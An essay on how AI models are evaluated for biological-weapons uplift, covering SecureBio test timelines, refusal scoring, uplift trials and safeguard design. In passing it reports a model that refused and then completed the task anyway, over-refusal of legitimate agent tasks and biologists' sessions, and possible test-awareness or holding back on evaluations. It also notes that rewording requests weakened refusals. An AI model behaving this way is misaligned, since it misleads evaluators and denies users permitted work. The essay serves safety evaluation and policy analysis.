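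The conversations were less conclusive, but the testers learned more from them about how the model reasons. When one expert described some samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study the expert knew of. It also misread some papers and kept defending a false conclusion until a tester pointed out the error.

SecureBio could not settle several questions that matter for deciding whether to release the model. The later checkpoint refused so many of one group of agent tasks that few results were usable. Sometimes it gave a refusal and then did part or all of the task anyway, so its refusal rate overstated how safe it was. Two of the three experts had trouble finding the limits of the model's knowledge in their own fields because it kept refusing to answer.

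The testers also could not tell how often the finished product would refuse, because OpenAI had switched off the separate biology filters on both checkpoints. SecureBio's figures for the earlier GPT-5.4 included the effect of such filters, so comparing the refusal rates would have been misleading. The testers found that rewording a request could weaken the refusals, but they did not systematically try to break through them.

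More days would have helped with that last gap. Most of the other gaps had more to do with access, since a version of the model that never refused would have removed them without extra testing time. SecureBio had such a version when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra later in the year. Testers who ask only for more time may therefore miss this improvement.

SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.5's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". This is an expert warning rather than a measurement of uplift.

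### What testers run at release

For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio got access on 26 October and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. SecureBio's summary became public on 2 December, 15 days after the release.

The early findings mattered most, because they gave OpenAI time to correct the model's failure to refuse one set of dangerous requests. If SecureBio had reported the fault only on 13 November, OpenAI would have had a weekend and one working day to fix it without delaying the release. Quick tests suit this sort of problem because a developer can change the model and the tester can rerun the same requests within days, whereas a trial with novices would have found the fault too late.

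Testers also have to decide how to count refusals, and the choice can greatly change a score. SecureBio leaves refused questions out. OpenAI counted refusals as successes for GPT-6 Astra to get a conservative upper bound. A model that refuses 40 questions out of 100 and gets 30 of the other 60 right would score 50 per cent by SecureBio's method, 70 per cent by OpenAI's and 30 per cent if refusals count as failures.

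OpenAI's GPT-6.2 report separates the biology tests for its High threshold from those for Critical, and lists some others as informational. Several of the newer tests concern original research, including Bio-Probe and Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory. In another, EUREKA-Bench, the model has to develop a new method for a prediction problem in computational biology, according to OpenAI's description, which Turner quotes. OpenAI measures the method's accuracy on results the model has not seen and grades its novelty separately.

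Scientific creativity in a model could lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody has anticipated, and OpenAI uses EUREKA-Bench as a proxy for it. The test is practical because software can check predictions such as a protein's stability. But finding a good way to make such predictions is very different from devising a new threat, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory.

Scores from such tests can be hard to interpret when they barely change. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews developers' safety reports, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the models did slightly worse than their predecessor on the tests for the High rating and slightly better on the tests for Critical. He doubts that they deserve the Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't". OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. A slightly lower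 score could reflect a weaker model, chance or a model that held back, and testers with a few days can't easily tell which.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 with people for hours rather than weeks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's safety report. Sixteen participants in each of two scenarios had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. If a working day is eight hours, participants worked about 7.5 times as fast with Mythos 5.2.

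No report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model seems to have helped people produce plans much sooner, which would be alarming if the plans were good, but they had serious problems. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but cited papers with little relevance and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

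The 15 days are also an estimate by graders, not the result of a comparison with people who worked without the model. In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2, but people are often poor judges of this. In RAND's red-team study, a team that praised its model wrote the worst plan. The increase from 8.4 days may partly reflect more ambitious submissions, which would take longer to reproduce.

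Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what result would have led to the opposite decision, and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The criticism is fair, because a short exercise is much more useful if the developer has said beforehand which score would make it stop.

Some developers of open-weight models test less. Meta's report on its Code World Model, a model for programming, compares the model's scores on public benchmarks with those of existing open models. A small team can do this quickly, and it gives some idea of whether the release would add to what people can already download. The comparison can't show whether the existing models are dangerous, and on a saturated benchmark a much more capable model would score about the same as the others.

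### When an old trial still applies

Whether developers can rely on an earlier trial when they release a new model depends on what the trial found. A reader of SecureBio's essay on the hierarchy of evidence pointed out that if one model has given people uplift, its more capable successors presumably would too. Developers then don't need to repeat the trial to establish that the danger exists, and the remaining question is whether the safeguards work.

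It is reasonable to assume that models become more capable over several generations, but a new release can do worse than the previous one on some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on two of SecureBio's biology tests, although it did better on others.

A finding of no uplift becomes outdated much faster, because a better model may get people past the point where they failed. OpenAI's o3, released in the spring before Active Site's trial, scored 44 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test. GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent in April 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent that autumn. Nobody knows how much a gain of about 17 points would help a novice in a laboratory, so researchers can't adjust the old result for newer models.

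Such a finding is still relevant to models no better than those in the trial, such as a new open-weight model with the abilities of a leading model from mid-2025. But it may understate the benefit if people have since become better at using models or have built tools around them. Active Site's trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the models it tested, so it can't rule one out for later models.

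A trial's findings about unaided novices should stay useful for longer. Righetti says that experts used to disagree widely about what novices could do, and that Active Site's trial gave them a baseline. If a later trial found that models raised success by, say, 15 percentage points, that baseline would make it easier to judge what the increase meant for security.

### Adding safeguards before the evidence arrives

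A developer can assume that its model is dangerous instead of waiting for a trial, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This makes sense if a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm.

Safeguards also take time to build. Righetti thinks recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of software engineers months to develop. A company that started only after a trial had found uplift would have to delay its next model or release it with rushed safeguards. If it starts early, it can find weaknesses and learn from customers' complaints while the risk is still low.

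The main drawback of conservative safeguards is that they interrupt people with legitimate questions. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". When a session triggered a safeguard, a less capable model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but that average covers all users, and the rate for biologists could be much higher. If biologists accounted for one session in 100 and the safeguards interrupted half of their sessions, those interruptions would add only half a percentage point to the overall rate.

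Two months later, Anthropic relaxed the biological safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for harm. The percentage alone doesn't show whether most of the original blocks had added little safety or Anthropic decided that greater usefulness justified some extra risk.

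Anthropic also offers the same model as Fable, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is open only to users the company has vetted. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos. This should make the safeguards less of an obstacle for established laboratories, but it helps students and amateurs less. It also makes safety depend partly on how well Anthropic checks applicants.

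Assuming that a model is dangerous works less well at the higher thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the model above the company's lower biological threshold and below the one for novel weapons, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". The company released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. It was already treating the model as able to help novices, so it did not have to prove this again. But it still needed to know whether the model could stand in for a rare expert, and the evidence on that was uncertain.

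The precaution is also only as effective as the safeguards, so developers have to test the safeguards instead. On the *BioTIER* prompts, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99 per cent of the safe requests but refused only 66 per cent of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent. Testers can measure these rates within days, but it is harder to show that filters will withstand a determined attacker who has months to look for a way round them.

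### A trial every six months

Righetti accepts that nobody can run a trial for every release. Instead, the METR post proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first and more often later, with several models in each. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show whether benchmark results still correspond to what people can do.

This works better for checking the benchmarks than for checking a particular product. If a model came out just after a trial started, the next trial would begin six months later and take participants eight weeks, finishing about 34 weeks after the model's release. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 12 weeks and Fable 5.1 after ten. At that pace, the model would be about three versions behind by the end of the trial, before anyone had analysed the results.

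Righetti also suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, in which researchers keep recruiting and observing new participants as models come out. This would keep pace with releases, but few participants would use each model. If a laboratory took 300 people a year, gave half of them the latest model and switched to a new one every two months, each model would have 25 users. Active Site's planners needed 75 people per group even for the very large effect they expected. Researchers might see a trend over several years, but they would learn little about any one model.

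The proposal depends on developers being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the filters or withdraw the model. People face a higher risk in the meantime, which Righetti considers tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely. The argument fails if the stakes are too high or the wait for the next trial is too long.

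Anthropic's change to Fable 5 shows that a company can alter the safeguards of a product already in use. That change loosened the safeguards, which customers presumably welcomed. Tightening them would take away something customers had come to rely on, so a company might want stronger evidence before doing it. Tightening also could not take back dangerous information the model had already given someone, and no company can change a stolen copy of its model.

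Periodic trials come too late for open-weight models. If a trial finds uplift four months after release, the developer of a closed model can restrict or withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the weights and can only use the finding in decisions about its next model. Somebody therefore has to run the trial before the weights are public.

A developer could first offer the model only through its own service and publish the weights after a trial. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in a similar order, though it did not report a trial with people. This would delay publication by several months, and competitors might publish comparable weights in the meantime, but the developer could act on the results of the trial. It could also skip the trial for a model clearly weaker than one that had already been through an adequate trial without showing uplift.

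### Benchmarks that predict uplift

In an essay for SecureBio, Jasper Götting suggests a way to apply one trial to many models. Researchers would record where participants failed and where a model helped them, then find or write benchmark tasks that depend on the same abilities. They would also check whether models that score higher on those tasks also help people more. If so, a developer could run the tasks on each new model before release. Götting expects this to cost about a tenth as much as measuring uplift directly.

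Götting calls such measures "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured features of the immune system to estimate how well a vaccine will protect people.

The DNA task in Active Site's trial gives an idea of how this might work. Of the 60 people who had access to models and requested materials, 29 used a workable approach, and 12 of those succeeded. If a newer model reliably recommended a workable approach, and all 60 people had followed its advice and succeeded at the same rate as the 29, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12.

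That estimate is probably too high, since the other 31 people may have been less able or might have ignored the advice. Another reader of Götting's essay had warned that linking a model's answers to participants' success requires many assumptions, and thought it would be more realistic to identify particular mistakes that newer models no longer make. The reanalysis identified such mistakes, which was useful even though it didn't give a new success rate.

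To test whether benchmark scores correlate with uplift, researchers would need to measure how much each of several models helps people. Participants in Active Site's trial could switch between models, so the trial produced one result for the whole collection. A single result is compatible with any relationship between scores and uplift. If researchers ran two trials a year and each produced one result, they would need two years to get four more. They could get results faster by giving each group in a trial a different model, but they would need many more participants.

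Even if benchmark scores tracked practical usefulness in past models, they might not in later ones. Götting notes that scores tend to rise smoothly, whereas usefulness can jump once models reach a certain level, as it did when AI agents became good enough at programming. Once a benchmark affects whether developers can release a model, they could also suppress the model's score while the underlying ability kept growing.

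Present benchmarks might not pass such a check, since models clearly helped novices in Zhang and colleagues' on-screen tests but made no clear difference in Active Site's laboratory study. These results show why someone has to measure how well on-screen tests predict laboratory results before relying on them. They don't prove that on-screen tests are useless, because the two studies had different participants and tasks.

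### Preparing harder tests in advance

Righetti argues that researchers should spend less time proving that today's models are safe and more time working out how to tell when later ones are dangerous. A test for that purpose has to be hard enough that only a model with a worrying ability could pass it, so that a high score is evidence of danger. A low score would still be reassuring.

Harder tests take longer to prepare, so researchers have to begin before a model can pass them. Righetti wants them to start piloting trials in which models assist teams of experts, although these would be much harder to run than a trial with novices. Even if a pilot found nothing alarming about current models, researchers would learn how to recruit the teams and define success, and they would have a method ready when a developer could no longer rule out the danger.

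A test can also be too hard, as Reflection AI's planning trial was. Researchers learn nothing from such a test unless they record partial progress. They also have to decide what level of success would require action, which OpenAI has not yet done for Sequitur Research's simulation.

### Judging the whole chain of steps

An attacker has to complete many steps, some of which can't be tested safely. To assess those, developers rely on published research, past cases and specialists' opinions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), published separately from its release documents, covers several kinds of risk and more than one model, and includes notes on how it covers unreleased models. Such a report doesn't have to be ready when a product is released, so its writers can spend longer weighing different evidence together.

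Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* for studying the whole chain of steps that leads to harm. This matters because improvements at separate steps multiply. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a group that reaches any step has a 20 per cent chance of completing it. The group's chance of completing all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 16 in 10,000. A model that doubles the chance at one step raises the total to 32 in 10,000. A model that doubles it at every step raises the total to 256 in 10,000, 16 times the original figure.

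A trial that covered only one of those steps would find the same doubling in both cases. Researchers who tested the whole chain could also find a step that the model didn't help with at all, and governments could then focus on keeping that step difficult. This is a good reason to be cautious about the figure from any single test, whether it is alarming or reassuring.

The drawback is that nobody knows the real probabilities. Few groups have attempted biological attacks, and a group competent enough to complete one step is more likely to complete the next. Expert opinion can't reliably replace the missing data. The virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey greatly overestimated Active Site's novices. Virologists know laboratory work better than almost anyone, so estimates for the less familiar parts of an attack could be further off.

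Specialists' assessments are most useful for choosing what to test. If specialists agree that one step matters most but disagree about how much a model helps with it, a trial of that step would be more useful than another general question set. A developer that uses specialists' opinions in place of tests should say which of its numbers are measurements and which are guesses.

### Could developers wait?

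Companies choose their own release dates, so "cannot" partly means that they won't slow down enough to run the trials. Götting writes that people who dismiss benchmarks altogether are demanding a quality of evidence that the field's costs and pace of release can't sustain. That is true at the present pace, but companies can change that pace. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 shows that a company can hold back a finished model from most customers, at least for two weeks, when a government asks.

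Waiting several months would be much worse. Scientists and other users would go without a better model, and a cautious company would lose customers to competitors that didn't wait. The delay would also do little for public safety if those competitors released equally capable models with weaker safeguards. A rule that applied to all of them would remove much of this disadvantage, but it would have to cover developers in several countries.

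Existing rules don't require companies to run the full set on every new model. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for them to give evaluators of the riskiest models adequate time, staff, computing power and access, but what counts as adequate depends on the method. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, which was enough for four question sets but not for trying systematically to break the safeguards. A laboratory trial would take months, so a company could give its evaluators everything they needed for benchmarks and red-teaming and still not find out what a novice could do with the model.
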